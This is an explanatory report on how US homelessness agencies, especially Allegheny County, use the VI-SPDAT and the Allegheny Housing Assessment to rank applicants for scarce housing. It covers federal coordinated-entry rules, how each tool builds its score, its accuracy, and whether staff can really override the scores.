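# Scoring tools for allocating scarce housing and social services: advice to staff or the deciding step

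## How scarce services are rationed and where a score enters

Public bodies that offer housing, home care or help in finding work often have fewer places than qualified applicants, so they must decide who goes without. Many use a prioritisation tool, which is a questionnaire or statistical model that gives each applicant a score. Staff use the scores to rank or group the people waiting. Most agencies introduced these tools to advise staff. Whether the score remains advice or becomes the deciding step depends on the tool and on what happens before and after scoring.

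Homelessness services in the United States are a clear example of the shortage. In January 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, had three kinds of longer-term housing for homeless people: 212 beds in bridge housing (temporary, for under two years), 939 in rapid rehousing (help with rent and with finding a flat) and 1,810 in permanent supportive housing (subsidised, with support services and no time limit). The figures come from *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), a paper by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research group that built the county's scoring model.

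People stay in these programmes for a long time, and a new applicant can get a place only when someone else leaves. Although the county had nearly 3,000 beds, only about 800 units came free in 2019, some 600 for single adults and 200 for families. The county assessed about 2,000 eligible households that year, roughly 1,450 single and 600 family, so it had room for about two in five of the single households and one in three of the families.

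The shortage was worst in permanent supportive housing, which offers the most support. Only 152 of its 729 units for single adults turned over in 2019, about 13 a month. A count of the waiting list that July found 369 single households, 85 of them chronically homeless, a federal category for disabled people with a long history of homelessness. Housing those 85 alone would have used more than six months of vacancies.

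These figures date from before the pandemic, and the national supply may now shrink. In June 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried to reserve $1.3 billion of its $4.04 billion homelessness grant programme for new projects, with priority for transitional housing and for services such as street outreach and addiction treatment. About 90% of the programme's money normally goes to permanent housing. The National Alliance to End Homelessness, an advocacy group, estimated that the plan put the housing of at least 97,000 people at risk, according to KERA News' *HUD wants to overhaul a homelessness response program* (2026). A federal judge struck the plan down in August. An appeals court has since let HUD collect and review applications while the case continues, according to *Five Ways HUD's Continuum of Care Funding Notices* (2026) from the Center on Budget and Policy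 Priorities, a policy institute that opposes the plan. Anyone who lost their home because of the plan would rejoin the queue, with fewer homes available.

### One applicant's path through coordinated entry

American regions run this queue through coordinated entry, a common process for assessing homeless people and referring them to housing programmes. The body in charge is the Continuum of Care, a local planning group of charities, public agencies and other organisations. The country has more than 400 of these groups. Details vary by region, so the example here is Pittsburgh's actual system and an imagined applicant to it, a single woman who has lost her flat and sleeps in a shelter.

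An applicant in Allegheny County phones or visits the Allegheny Link, the office that runs coordinated entry for the county, or a county field team refers her. Other regions use a hotline, a central office, or a "no wrong door" approach in which any provider can do the assessment. Tanisha Thomas, a mother in Fort Worth whom KERA News interviewed, called 2-1-1, the Texas helpline, after losing her job and eventually got 18 months of rental assistance. At this stage nearly everything depends on the applicant, because nobody can rank a person who never makes contact.

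A Link worker then confirms that the woman is homeless and asks about military service, domestic violence and past spells of homelessness. Until August 2020 the worker also read out the VI-SPDAT, an interview questionnaire that took up to 45 minutes. This gave the worker some influence over the score. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier interviews in which the answers, and so the score, varied with the applicant's trust in the caseworker and the interviewer's skill at prompting. The county now uses the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a model that computes the score from administrative records.

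The worker cannot edit the AHA score, but can run a second, shorter questionnaire alongside it. County rules require this when the applicant's records are likely to be sparse, for instance because the applicant moved to the county within the last 90 days or is fleeing domestic violence. Workers sometimes use it in other cases, and must then record their reason. The higher of the two scores counts, so the questionnaire can raise an applicant's score but never lower it.

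The worker then checks what the woman is eligible for. Under the rules that the Centre for Social Data Analytics set out in 2020, people with a moderate or moderately high score were eligible for bridge housing and rapid rehousing, and people with a high score were eligible for permanent supportive housing, which also requires a disabling condition. The worker also checks whether the woman counts as chronically homeless, which means that she is disabled and has been homeless either for twelve months without a break or in at least four episodes that add up to twelve months over three years. That status can move her ahead of others. The worker establishes facts at this step and has little discretion in weighing them.

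A coordinator then puts her on the waiting list for each suitable type of housing. A score above the cut-off gets her onto the list but doesn't guarantee her housing. The Centre for Social Data Analytics reports that county officials had complained about this under the VI-SPDAT, because too many people scored high enough to join the list but too low ever to be served. Staff also have to reach her at least every 45 days. If they don't, and she is not enrolled in a shelter or a street outreach programme, she comes off the list. Our applicant stays on the list while she is in the shelter, but if she left and lost her phone, she could lose her place even though her score hadn't changed.

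When a housing provider has a vacancy, it asks the county for a referral. Under the 2019 procedure, a Link coordinator contacted the person at the top of the list, rechecked their eligibility and sent their details to the provider.

The applicant then decides whether to accept the offer, but may be in hospital or jail when it comes. In training slides on its coordinated-entry rules, HUD tells regions to write down what happens after a refusal and to give people a way to appeal coordinated-entry decisions. Providers need not hold a unit open indefinitely for someone who is not ready; the region may refer the next household instead. If the woman accepts, the provider enrols her and she gets a case manager and help with housing, though she may not have a flat yet.

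People are scored well before a unit is available, and the score determines the order in which their names later come up. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strict eligibility rules leave Allegheny's intake workers little power to move someone on the list, far less than officials have when they decide bail or screen reports of child maltreatment. Staff still affect when a person gets a referral, because they have to maintain the list and find the people on it.

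Chicago's system similarly scores applicants on their answers and gives those with the highest scores priority for referrals, according to guidance from All Chicago, a local homelessness organisation. A leadership team has some discretion because it can change the scoring for everyone, but caseworkers can't use that discretion in individual cases.

### What federal law requires

Some regions adopted scoring under federal pressure, and published accounts disagree about when that pressure began. Cheng and colleagues write that federal rules began to encourage risk assessment tools in 2008. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (Rice, Milburn, Vayanos and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Los Angeles system, dates the federal requirement to 2012.

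HUD's own texts date the requirement for a standardised assessment tool to 2012. HUD's *Homeless Emergency Assistance and Rapid Transition to Housing* (2012) is an interim regulation published on 31 July 2012 and effective from 30 August. It requires every Continuum of Care to run a centralised or coordinated assessment system, defined as one that includes "a comprehensive and standardized assessment tool". A later checklist, HUD's *Coordinated Entry Process Self-Assessment*, lists the standardised tool among the core requirements "since 2012". The regulation rests on a statute that Congress passed only in May 2009, so it could not have imposed a binding duty in 2008. The earlier date may reflect pilot schemes, since HUD said it learned the value of coordinated assessment from a rehousing demonstration programme and a prevention programme.

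In January 2017, HUD issued Notice CPD-17-01, which added further requirements for coordinated entry. Regions had until 23 January 2018 to comply. Some of the confusion over dates probably arises because these detailed instructions came after the original duty.

Both the regulation and the 2017 notice were still in force in late 2026. A September 2026 copy of the regulation, HUD's *24 CFR Part 578*, still includes the standardised tool in its definition of an assessment system. It also requires each region to follow written policies for choosing which eligible people receive each type of housing. HUD's guidance of 16 June 2026 states that the 2017 notice "remains effective". Sequeira reports in *Trump shifts homelessness grants toward treatment, enforcement* that HUD's newest proposal, published on 11 September, would change its bonuses to regions in favour of treatment, sober housing and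 cooperation with police. That dispute is about which services get money and is separate from the duty to assess people in a standard way.

HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled the department's guidance on the order in which people should enter permanent supportive housing. Under the 2026 guidance, regions no longer have to dedicate all such housing to chronically homeless people, although existing grant agreements still bind individual projects. Regions may now set priorities by local need, as long as they follow civil rights law and the rule that permanent supportive housing goes to households with a disabled member.

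Federal law has never required communities to set priorities by score alone, so a region that relies on the score alone has chosen to do so. In its 2012 rule, HUD expected that "the form, detail, and use of that tool" would vary between communities. HUD's training slides list several ways to set priorities: a standard tool, locally chosen factors and points, case conferencing (a meeting at which staff discuss individual cases), or a mixture.

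### Four rules for choosing among people who qualify

A region that has to write a priority policy can choose among several principles, and a score suits only some of them.

- First come, first served gives the next place to whoever has waited longest.
- A lottery gives everyone who qualifies the same chance, or a chance weighted by some agreed factor.
- A vulnerability rule gives the place to the person who is expected to suffer most harm without it.
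- An expected-benefit rule gives the place to the person whose prospects it would improve most.

The first two need little more than a date or a list of names. They also ignore how badly people need the service, and a queue favours those who heard about it early and could stay in touch. American policy has tended to prioritise people by vulnerability. NAHRO's *HUD Publishes Coordinated Entry Requirements for Homeless Assistance Programs*, a notice from an association of housing officials, describes the aim of coordinated entry as helping communities prioritise the people most in need.

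Ranking people by vulnerability can select different people than ranking them by expected benefit. A vulnerability rule ranks people by *h₀*, their chance of serious harm without the service. An expected-benefit rule ranks them by *h₀ − h₁*, where *h₁* is their chance of serious harm with it. Suppose Ann has an 80% chance of serious harm without a flat and a 70% chance with one, while Ben's chances are 50% and 15%. The vulnerability rule houses Ann because her risk without a flat is higher, but the expected-benefit rule houses Ben because a flat would lower his risk by 35 percentage points and hers by only 10.

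The second rule is also harder to apply, because it requires forecasting how each person would do with housing and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. It can also be criticized on moral grounds, since it may pass over the people in the worst condition because a flat alone would do too little for them. The reply is that a place that changes little for Ann could have helped Ben a great deal.

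The answer also depends on which service is on offer. Rice and colleagues point out that some people with low vulnerability scores may need permanent supportive housing, while some with high scores may manage with rapid rehousing. They treat ranking people by vulnerability and allocating housing as separate decisions, and warn that a fair ranking does not guarantee a fair allocation. A region that simply gives its most intensive housing to its highest scorers has merged the two decisions, perhaps without realizing it.

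### The time of front-line staff

Written priorities cover flats and beds but give much less guidance on staff time, which is also scarce. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky made this shortage of time central to *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), his book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have real discretion over how to treat them.

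Lipsky argued that such workers can almost never do the job the way their training and ideals call for. They have too many cases, and extra resources bring little relief because demand tends to grow when a service improves. Their goals are vague or in conflict. So the workers ration services themselves. They sort people into a few familiar types and handle each type in a set way. They let queues, forms and repeat visits discourage some applicants, and they may favour the cases most likely to turn out well, a practice known as creaming. Lipsky thought workers relied on these routines because they needed them to get through the day, not because they were lazy. He also thought that the routines, added together, were the policy that citizens actually experienced.

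Coordinated entry staff face the same pressure. Two thousand VI-SPDAT interviews a year, at up to 45 minutes each, could take 1,500 hours, not counting the time spent looking for flats. The 45-day contact rule reduces the time staff spend trying to reach people but disadvantages those who are hard to find. Chicago's policy explicitly directs limited resources towards those most likely to receive a referral.

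A standard score takes over part of the sorting that Lipsky described. The workers he described made up their own shortcuts and could drop them when a case seemed to call for it, whereas the score comes from a vendor, a modelling team or a committee. In Allegheny County, even a worker who only wants to add the second questionnaire has to record why.

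## What the tools compute and what their designers intended

Allegheny County used the VI-SPDAT, which counts the problems a homeless person reports in an interview. The county replaced it with the AHA, which uses public records to estimate how likely the person is to end up in hospital, in jail or back in a shelter within a year. The tools' designers intended different uses for the scores, but neither tool was meant only to give caseworkers another opinion to weigh.

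### Seventeen points from a short interview

OrgCode, a consulting company, and Community Solutions, a non-profit, created the VI-SPDAT in the summer of 2013 by merging two older tools. One was the Vulnerability Index, a survey used in street outreach to identify long-term homelessness and medical danger. The other was the short form of OrgCode's Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (SPDAT). The full SPDAT is much longer, and only trained staff may carry it out. The new tool was free, and its makers promoted it as a way to meet HUD's requirement for a standard assessment.

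Most communities came to know version 2. Its form for single adults, the *Vulnerability Index* (2015) by OrgCode and Community Solutions, has 27 numbered questions and a maximum score of 17 points.

| Part of the form | Points | What earns each point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outside the shelter system; a full year homeless, or four episodes in three years |
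| Risks | 4 | Four contacts with emergency services or police in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky activities |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic needs; homelessness caused by a relationship |
| Wellness | 6 | Physical health; substance use; mental health; all three of these together; medication not taken as prescribed; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma |

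Every point counts the same, and one "yes" is usually enough to earn a point. Six questions about physical health share a single point, so a pregnant woman with heart disease scores no higher on health than a man who says only that he avoids getting help when he is ill. The exception is that having physical, mental and substance-use problems together earns an extra point, for a total of four instead of three. A person who refuses a question gets no point for it.

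Suppose the imagined applicant in the Pittsburgh shelter had taken this interview. She is 45 and became homeless two months ago. In the past six months she has been to an emergency room once, called a crisis line twice and talked to the police once, as a witness. These four contacts earn her one point. She also gets one point each for owing her old landlord money, having no planned activities, losing her home through a break-up with her partner, having a chronic lung condition and not using her prescribed inhaler. Her total is 6. If she also said that abuse had led to her homelessness and that a mental health problem would make it hard to live alone, her total would be 8.

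Those two answers would move her into another band. The form recommends "no housing intervention" for 0 to 3 points, "an assessment for" rapid rehousing for 4 to 7, and "an assessment for" permanent supportive housing for 8 or more. A high score therefore leads to a fuller assessment and does not award a flat. Some published accounts leave that step out. The Housing Studies Association's *Racial equity demands bespoke homeless assessments* describes the bands as eligibility for housing and puts the cut-off for permanent housing at 9.

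Someone in the lowest band, with 3 points for example, gets neither housing help nor a fuller assessment. So even under the designers' plan, a few minutes of questions could decide whether a low scorer gets help, at least for the time being.

### Triage, with a second assessment to follow

*The Vulnerability Index* (2014), the makers' manual from Community Solutions and OrgCode, compares homelessness to a disaster that sends crowds of people to an emergency department. In this comparison, the VI-SPDAT is the triage desk, where staff ask a few questions to see who needs attention first, and the full SPDAT is the doctor's examination. The full SPDAT can draw on observation, documents and, if the client agrees, what other professionals know. The VI-SPDAT relies entirely on what the client says, and volunteers can administer it.

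The makers said version 2 took under seven minutes, far less than the upper end of 45 minutes that Allegheny County reported. Local additions may explain part of the gap, since the manual allowed communities to add unscored questions.

Community Solutions and OrgCode did not insist on the examination, though. Their manual allowed communities to refer clients to housing directly from the VI-SPDAT score, a practice they called "less precise". They also told agencies not to let case managers decide borderline cases, because individual discretion would make the process less consistent and less transparent. For doubtful scores, they recommended the full SPDAT or another assessment tool. They meant the score to be advice, but mainly about who should get which standardised assessment. A community that had only the VI-SPDAT therefore had little to check the score against before making a referral.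 The VI-SPDAT was designed for places too busy to give everyone the full SPDAT, and those places were also the most likely to use only the short version.

By 2020 OrgCode was claiming less for the tool. The 2014 manual had presented it as a way to determine an "acuity score", a measure of how severe and complicated someone's needs are. OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) states that the VI-SPDAT "does not determine acuity", and that nobody can establish acuity from a client's own account alone. It tells communities to treat the score as one variable among many, alongside others such as military service, domestic violence and income, and disclaims legal responsibility for any decision they make with the tool. Yet OrgCode kept version 2's score ranges and the suggested course of action for each.

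Hamilton, Ontario, passed the warning on to its shelters. Its *VI-SPDAT Version 3 How-To* (2022) calls the questionnaire "a decision assistance tool not a decision-making tool". Indigenous clients don't have to take it, but the How-To warns staff that a client without a VI-SPDAT is not properly triaged on the city's list of homeless people, which could delay their connection to housing.

In December 2020, seven months after issuing the new workbook, OrgCode called in *The Time Seems Right* for an end to the VI-SPDAT, "just not right away", and for a replacement designed with equity in mind. According to a brief by the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022), the company worried that communities were not using the tool as intended and that arguments about it might distract from ending homelessness. OrgCode also complained that researchers had evaluated the tool without asking its creators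 what it was for. In a follow-up post, OrgCode said the full SPDAT would continue.

The committees in charge of coordinated entry in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which contains Minneapolis, had already voted in March 2020 to stop using the VI-SPDAT (Hennepin County, 2020). They cited a study that found it favoured white people, and a concern that the interview traumatised households unnecessarily. San Bernardino County in California still had version 3, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), on a county website in November 2024, after OrgCode had stopped supporting it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that agencies there were still using it.

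### How the first AHA built its score

Allegheny County objected to the VI-SPDAT partly because it relied on applicants' honesty and memory. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found that many applicants with a jail record had told interviewers they had never been in jail. The county already held much of the relevant history in a data warehouse that joins records from courts, jails, child welfare, public housing, homeless services and publicly funded health care. The Centre proposed using those records to predict what would happen to each applicant over the next year.

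The tool's designers wanted to predict long-term homelessness, but no record shows it directly. A person who stops appearing at shelters may have found a flat, left the county or started sleeping outside. The designers built some trial models anyway, but the people the models ranked as most likely to stay homeless were no more likely to die within a year than anyone else. This made the designers doubt that the models identified the people in most danger.

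The designers chose three events as stand-ins for harm: a psychiatric inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), a booking into the county jail, and repeated visits to an emergency room. They tried a fourth, contact with addiction services, but dropped it, partly because going into treatment may be a good sign. The records had no usable data on domestic violence, so Link staff continued to ask about it separately.

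The Centre trained a separate model for each event on 5,531 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017. Each model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts about a person by weights and turns the total into a probability. The designers used LASSO, a variant that sets the weights of unhelpful facts to zero. Of 1,106 possible facts about an applicant and their household, the jail model kept 34, the emergency-room model 25 and the inpatient model 77. The 2020 models did not use race.

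The rest is bookkeeping. Each model gives the applicant a score from 1 to 20, which converts into points:

- 20 is worth 5 points
- 18 or 19 is worth 4
- 15 to 17 is worth 3
- 10 to 14 is worth 2
- 5 to 9 is worth 1

Anything lower earns no points. An applicant with 19 on the inpatient model, 16 on the emergency-room model and 8 on the jail model gets 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 points out of a possible 15. The Centre then divided the totals into ten groups of equal size and numbered them from 1 to 10. An AHA score of 10 means that a person's total falls in roughly the top tenth; it does not measure their absolute risk. The designers chose to add points rather than predict "any of the three events" because a single combined event would have favoured people at risk of the most common one, emergency-room visits.

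The Centre compared the AHA with the VI-SPDAT by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On cases kept out of training, the AHA's AUC was 0.83 for inpatient stays, 0.79 for emergency-room visits and 0.71 for jail. The VI-SPDAT's AUCs were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57.

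The comparison favoured the AHA because the Centre built it to predict exactly those three events, while the makers of the VI-SPDAT wanted a broad picture of need. The data on those events also come from the same agencies as the predictors. Someone who is seriously ill but cannot get to a hospital leaves few records, so the model rates them as low risk. The Centre acknowledged this problem and therefore checked the scores against deaths, which do not depend on service use in the same way. Applicants who scored 10 were 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as those who scored lower, which is good evidence that the score reflects real danger as well as heavy use of services.

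The choice of tool made a large difference to who would get housed. The Centre simulated the allocation of 415 places for single people under the same priority rules, once with each score. 176 people got a place both times, and the other 239 places went to different people. Under the AHA, 56 fewer chronically homeless people got a place than under the other score.

The AHA's designers gave its score a larger role than the VI-SPDAT's makers had claimed for theirs. The Centre wrote in 2020 that AHA scores, eligibility rules and priority rules would determine who joined the waiting list and who moved from it into a bed. It forecast how many places would fall vacant and drew up four priority groups to match, so that nobody would join the list without a real chance of a place. When a place came up, it would go to whoever had waited longest in the highest group. If the list grew too long, the county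 could abolish the lowest group. The VI-SPDAT's bands, by contrast, stay the same however many vacancies a city has.

### A questionnaire for people with thin records

The second questionnaire available to Link workers is the alternative assessment, or Alt-AHA. The Centre built it from old VI-SPDAT interviews. The designers removed 39 questions that staff had disliked asking or that repeated others, then trained new models to predict the same three events from the remaining answers.

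The Alt-AHA's combined score had AUCs of 0.78 for inpatient stays, 0.74 for emergency-room visits and 0.70 for jail. These figures are somewhat inflated because they include the cases used in training, but the separate models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.79 on new cases. The Alt-AHA predicted these events far better than the VI-SPDAT did, although both tools start from much the same interviews. Much of the VI-SPDAT's weakness at predicting them therefore seems to have come from its scoring, which gives every point equal weight, and only part from clients who forget or conceal things.

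The 90-day test for thin records is crude, because at the AHA's launch it checked only how long ago the county had created the applicant's client number. A man whose number dates from one shelter stay ten years ago passes, even if he has since seen only doctors paid by private insurance, whose records the county doesn't have. Under the 2020 rules, a single person who failed the test took only the Alt-AHA. The higher-score rule applied to families, who took both the AHA and the Alt-AHA.

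Taking the higher score protects people whom the records miss. It also gives everyone who takes both tests two chances to score high. If an applicant had a 10% chance of scoring 10 on each test and the results were unrelated, taking both would raise that chance to 19%. In reality the two scores tend to agree, so the gain is smaller, but applicants whose worker opens the second questionnaire still have some advantage.

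### The 2025 update

In August 2025 the county began using a new version of the AHA, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (January 2026) describes. The new version also predicts whether the applicant will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach in the next twelve months, an outcome the Centre had rejected in 2020. The county had found that the earlier version, which it had been using to rank homeless people for housing, was barely better than chance at predicting this continued homelessness (AUC 0.54).

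The homelessness model now accounts for half of the total because its points count three times as much, with a maximum of 15 compared with 5 for each of the three older models. Suppose the applicant with 8 points from the older models scores 12 on the homelessness model, which adds 6 points and brings her total to 14. A man with no points from the older models but a score of 20 on the homelessness model has 15 and overtakes her. The new weighting also moves places from women to men, since 38% of men and 26% of women in the county's data were homeless again within a year. Among single people who score 10, the share of women falls from 30% to 23%.

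Retraining the model was a problem because, since 2020, people with high AHA scores had been more likely to get housing. If housing kept them out of hospital, a model trained on their histories would associate their characteristics with low risk and give low scores to later applicants like them.

The county dealt with this by training the model only on applicants who didn't get a place, and giving extra weight to those who closely resembled people who got one. Under the usual formula for this method, an applicant who had an 80% chance of a place but didn't get one counts five times as much as an applicant who had no chance. The resulting model estimates what would happen to each person without housing.

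The correction works only to the extent that the county can explain who got housed. Its estimate of each person's chance of being housed used their scores, whether they were chronically homeless or in a priority group, and who their caseworker was. These factors don't show why some high scorers went without housing. Some had probably lost touch with the office or were in jail when a unit became available, and they may have been worse off than the high scorers who moved in.

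The new models are random forests, which combine many decision trees, and were trained on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024. The county also lists race and ethnicity among the data the models could use, a change from the 2020 design. In a trial on applicants from March to May 2025, 19% of those who scored 10 on the new version had a shelter or outreach contact within two weeks, compared with 15% of those who scored 10 on the old one.

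The published accuracy for inpatient stays is now much lower than it was. The Centre's AUC of 0.83 came from cases in 2016 and 2017. When the county tested a November 2020 revision of the model on its newer data, the AUC was 0.66, and the 2025 version raised it to 0.71. The two tests covered different years and somewhat different groups of people, so decay in the model may not explain the whole drop. Still, the 2020 figures are not a reliable guide to the accuracy of the tool that Link staff use today.

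### What a score of 10 says about one person

The county publishes its current figures in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*. Among people who score 10, 29% have a psychiatric inpatient stay within a year, against 12% of all applicants. The people who score 10 account for 26% of everyone who has such a stay. Applied to 1,000 applicants, those percentages come out roughly like this:

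| AHA score | Inpatient stay | No inpatient stay | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 77 | 108 |
| 1 to 9 | 89 | 803 | 892 |
| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

An applicant who scores a 10 has a 29% chance of an inpatient stay, nearly three times the chance for people with lower scores, which is about 10%. A worker still cannot conclude that the applicant will be admitted, because seven in ten people with a 10 are not. A lower score does not mean that someone is safe either, since about three-quarters of all the people who go into a psychiatric ward scored below 10.

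For the other events, the shares among people who score 10 are 39% for jail bookings (against a base rate of 16%), 46% for repeated emergency-room visits (24%) and 58% for homelessness (32%). Homelessness is the only one of the four events that happens to most people who score 10.

The overall score also combines four predictions, so it doesn't show what kind of trouble a person is likely to face. When the county ranks people by the inpatient model alone, 48% of the top tenth have an inpatient stay, compared with 29% of those who score 10 overall. The overall figure is lower because some people score 10 for their predicted risk of jail or continued homelessness, and their risk of a psychiatric crisis may be ordinary. A worker who wants to know what help someone needs has to look at the separate predictions.

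Local knowledge can justify a different estimate for one person, but only if the model's data doesn't already include it. A threat that a former partner made yesterday could justify a change because it is not in the records. A recent Medicaid-funded hospital stay is probably there already, so a worker who raises the estimate because of it counts it twice.

### Predicted harm and expected benefit

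The county has pointed out that serving the highest-scoring tenth of applicants would let it intervene in more than 20% of the harms it observes, but intervening in a harm does not necessarily prevent it. On its web page, the county describes its aim as giving priority to "those who are at highest need and would benefit from it the most". The people with the highest need can be different from those who would benefit most, as Ann and Ben were, and the AHA estimates only need.

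Across a whole waiting list, ranking applicants by risk can prevent less harm than ranking them by how much a flat would reduce that risk. Suppose ten flats are free. Ten high-risk applicants each have a 60% chance of an inpatient stay without a flat and a 50% chance with one. Ten moderate-risk applicants each have a 30% chance without a flat and a 10% chance with one. A perfectly accurate model of harm would rank the high-risk applicants first. Housing them would reduce the expected number of stays among them from six to five, preventing one. Housing the moderate-risk applicants would reduce the expected number among them from three to one, preventing two. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't help, since its predictions are already correct.

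Ranking by harm and ranking by benefit give the same order if housing eliminates everyone's risk or cuts it by the same proportion. Allegheny County makes an argument of this kind for the new homelessness model, citing evidence that rapid rehousing and permanent supportive housing "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. If so, a place prevents the most homelessness when it goes to the people most likely to stay homeless without one.

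On that assumption, the county's figures give a rough estimate of the update's benefit. Of 100 applicants chosen at random, about 32 would be homeless again within a year without housing, so giving all 100 a place would keep 32 people out of homelessness. That number rises to 41 if the places go to applicants with old scores of 8 to 10, and to 56 if they go to those with new scores of 8 to 10. Changing what the model predicts would let the same 100 places keep 15 more people out of homelessness.

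The assumption is strong, because rapid rehousing can pay someone's rent for longer than the twelve months the county counts, so a low rate of return in that period may partly reflect help that has not run out yet. The argument also covers only half of the score. The county doesn't claim that a flat eliminates jail bookings, psychiatric admissions or emergency-room visits, and a flat is unlikely to do so, since it does nothing about an outstanding warrant, for example. Two applicants can have the same AHA total, one mostly from the jail model and the other mostly from the homelessness model, and a flat may do far more for the second.

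Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler tested allocation by expected benefit in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), using records from the homelessness services of a large American metropolitan area. They estimated each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each type of service, then used a computer to search for the assignment of households to existing places that would produce the fewest returns to homelessness. The assignment it found had substantially fewer predicted returns than the actual one.

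Those gains are forecasts, since nobody carried out the new assignment. The forecasts are also reliable only if the records contain whatever led staff to give one household a more intensive service than another. If caseworkers sent the most troubled families to the most supportive programmes for reasons they never wrote down, the programmes will look less effective than they are. The new assignment also raised the predicted chance of returning to homelessness for a significant fraction of households, compared with the assignment they actually got.

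## How to tell whether a score advises or decides

Most algorithms in the research literature on homelessness only make predictions, unlike the one Kube, Das and Fowler tested. In *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research*, Moon and Guha (2024) examined 57 papers from 1998 to 2023, nearly all of them about the United States or Canada. The papers describe 58 algorithms, which Moon and Guha classified by type of output.

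| Output | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| A person's risk of homelessness | 23 |
| An allocation of resources | 15 |
| A person's risk of related harms, such as emergency-room visits | 8 |
| Influential people in a social network | 7 |
| The next service a person will get | 6 |

The counts add up to 59, so at least one of the 58 algorithms must have two codes. The two kinds of risk model together make up 31 of the 58.

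Moon and Guha criticize research on risk models for conflating predicting risk with deciding allocation, saying that designers predict who is in danger and assume those people should get the scarce service. The models' inputs support this criticism. Only 1 of the 23 models of homelessness risk used information about the housing or services a person needed, and only 4 used information about service providers. Of the 15 allocation models, 10 used information about needs and 12 used information about providers.

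The review covers only published research, so it may have missed proprietary tools and can't show how many agencies make the same jump. The allocation models aren't ready to use as an alternative, since most were simulations and some ran on invented data.

A risk score affects people only once someone uses it to allocate places, and even then staff may be able to change the result.

### Four tests

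Four questions help to show whether a score is advice or the deciding step:

- Authority: may the worker depart from the score?
- Information: does the worker know anything relevant that the score leaves out?
- Capacity: does the worker have time to use that knowledge?
- Effect: would a different score, all else equal, change who is served?

Authority is the easiest to check because doing so mostly means reading the rules. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an unnamed American county with a model and a second questionnaire much like Allegheny's. A worker who thinks both scores are too low can, in rare cases, file a request for priority. This gives her the authority to start another procedure, but not to enter a score of 10 herself.

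Staff may not use the discretion that a written policy gives them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers ten documents about controversial American risk assessment tools, all of which stress human discretion as a safeguard. In one of them, Allegheny County assures the public that supervisors have "full discretion" over the calls that its child-welfare tool scores. This is good evidence that supervisors are allowed to depart from the score, but not that they do. The rules for caseworkers can also leave out people with more power. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), a Los Angeles policymaker says that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to go ahead regardless of the client's VI-SPDAT score.

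A worker with authority also needs a reason to use it, and that reason usually comes from information. The same interviewee pointed out that the Los Angeles database doesn't necessarily record a client's exact disability or illness. One client may have a prosthetic leg and asthma, and another may have schizophrenia and a serious lung disease. A caseworker who has met both knows how different their needs are, but a clerk who sees only the database may not.

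Researchers can check for this kind of knowledge statistically. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine, then calculated how swapping the admission decisions within each pair would have changed the doctors' record. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made the record worse in 42, better in 2 and no different in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swaps should have improved their record about as often as they worsened it. The doctors must have been using other information, perhaps whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

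Yet the doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that admits everyone who scores above 1. A worker can therefore have valuable information and still be less accurate overall than the tool, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether the worker has anything to add.

The method is harder to use for housing. Alur and colleagues caution that they did not account for decisions that themselves change the outcome, as giving someone a flat is meant to do. An agency could instead ask caseworkers to write down a forecast for each applicant, then compare those forecasts with what happened to people who got no place. Even a good result would show only that the caseworkers know something, not that their knowledge affects the decision.

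Staff often don't review scores because they lack the time. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 cases would take one person 333 hours, or about nine weeks full-time. If the office sets aside only two weeks of that person's time, more than three-quarters of the scores will stand without review, whatever the rules allow. One of the policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed worried that under this kind of pressure a suggestion "becomes a rule".

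Time alone doesn't guarantee a review either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and knowledge correspond roughly to authority and information. Fitting intentions are a useful addition, because someone who could correct a bad score but won't make the effort is no safeguard. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Virginia differed widely in whether they followed a risk tool's advice, so the same score could have much more influence in one courtroom than in another.

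The effect test detects all of these influences because it compares results when only the score changes and the applicant, worker and vacancies stay the same. Let *D(s, w)* be 1 if a person with score *s* gets a place when the worker holds information *w*, and 0 if not. The score affects that person if *D(s, w)* differs from *D(s′, w)* for some other score *s′*.

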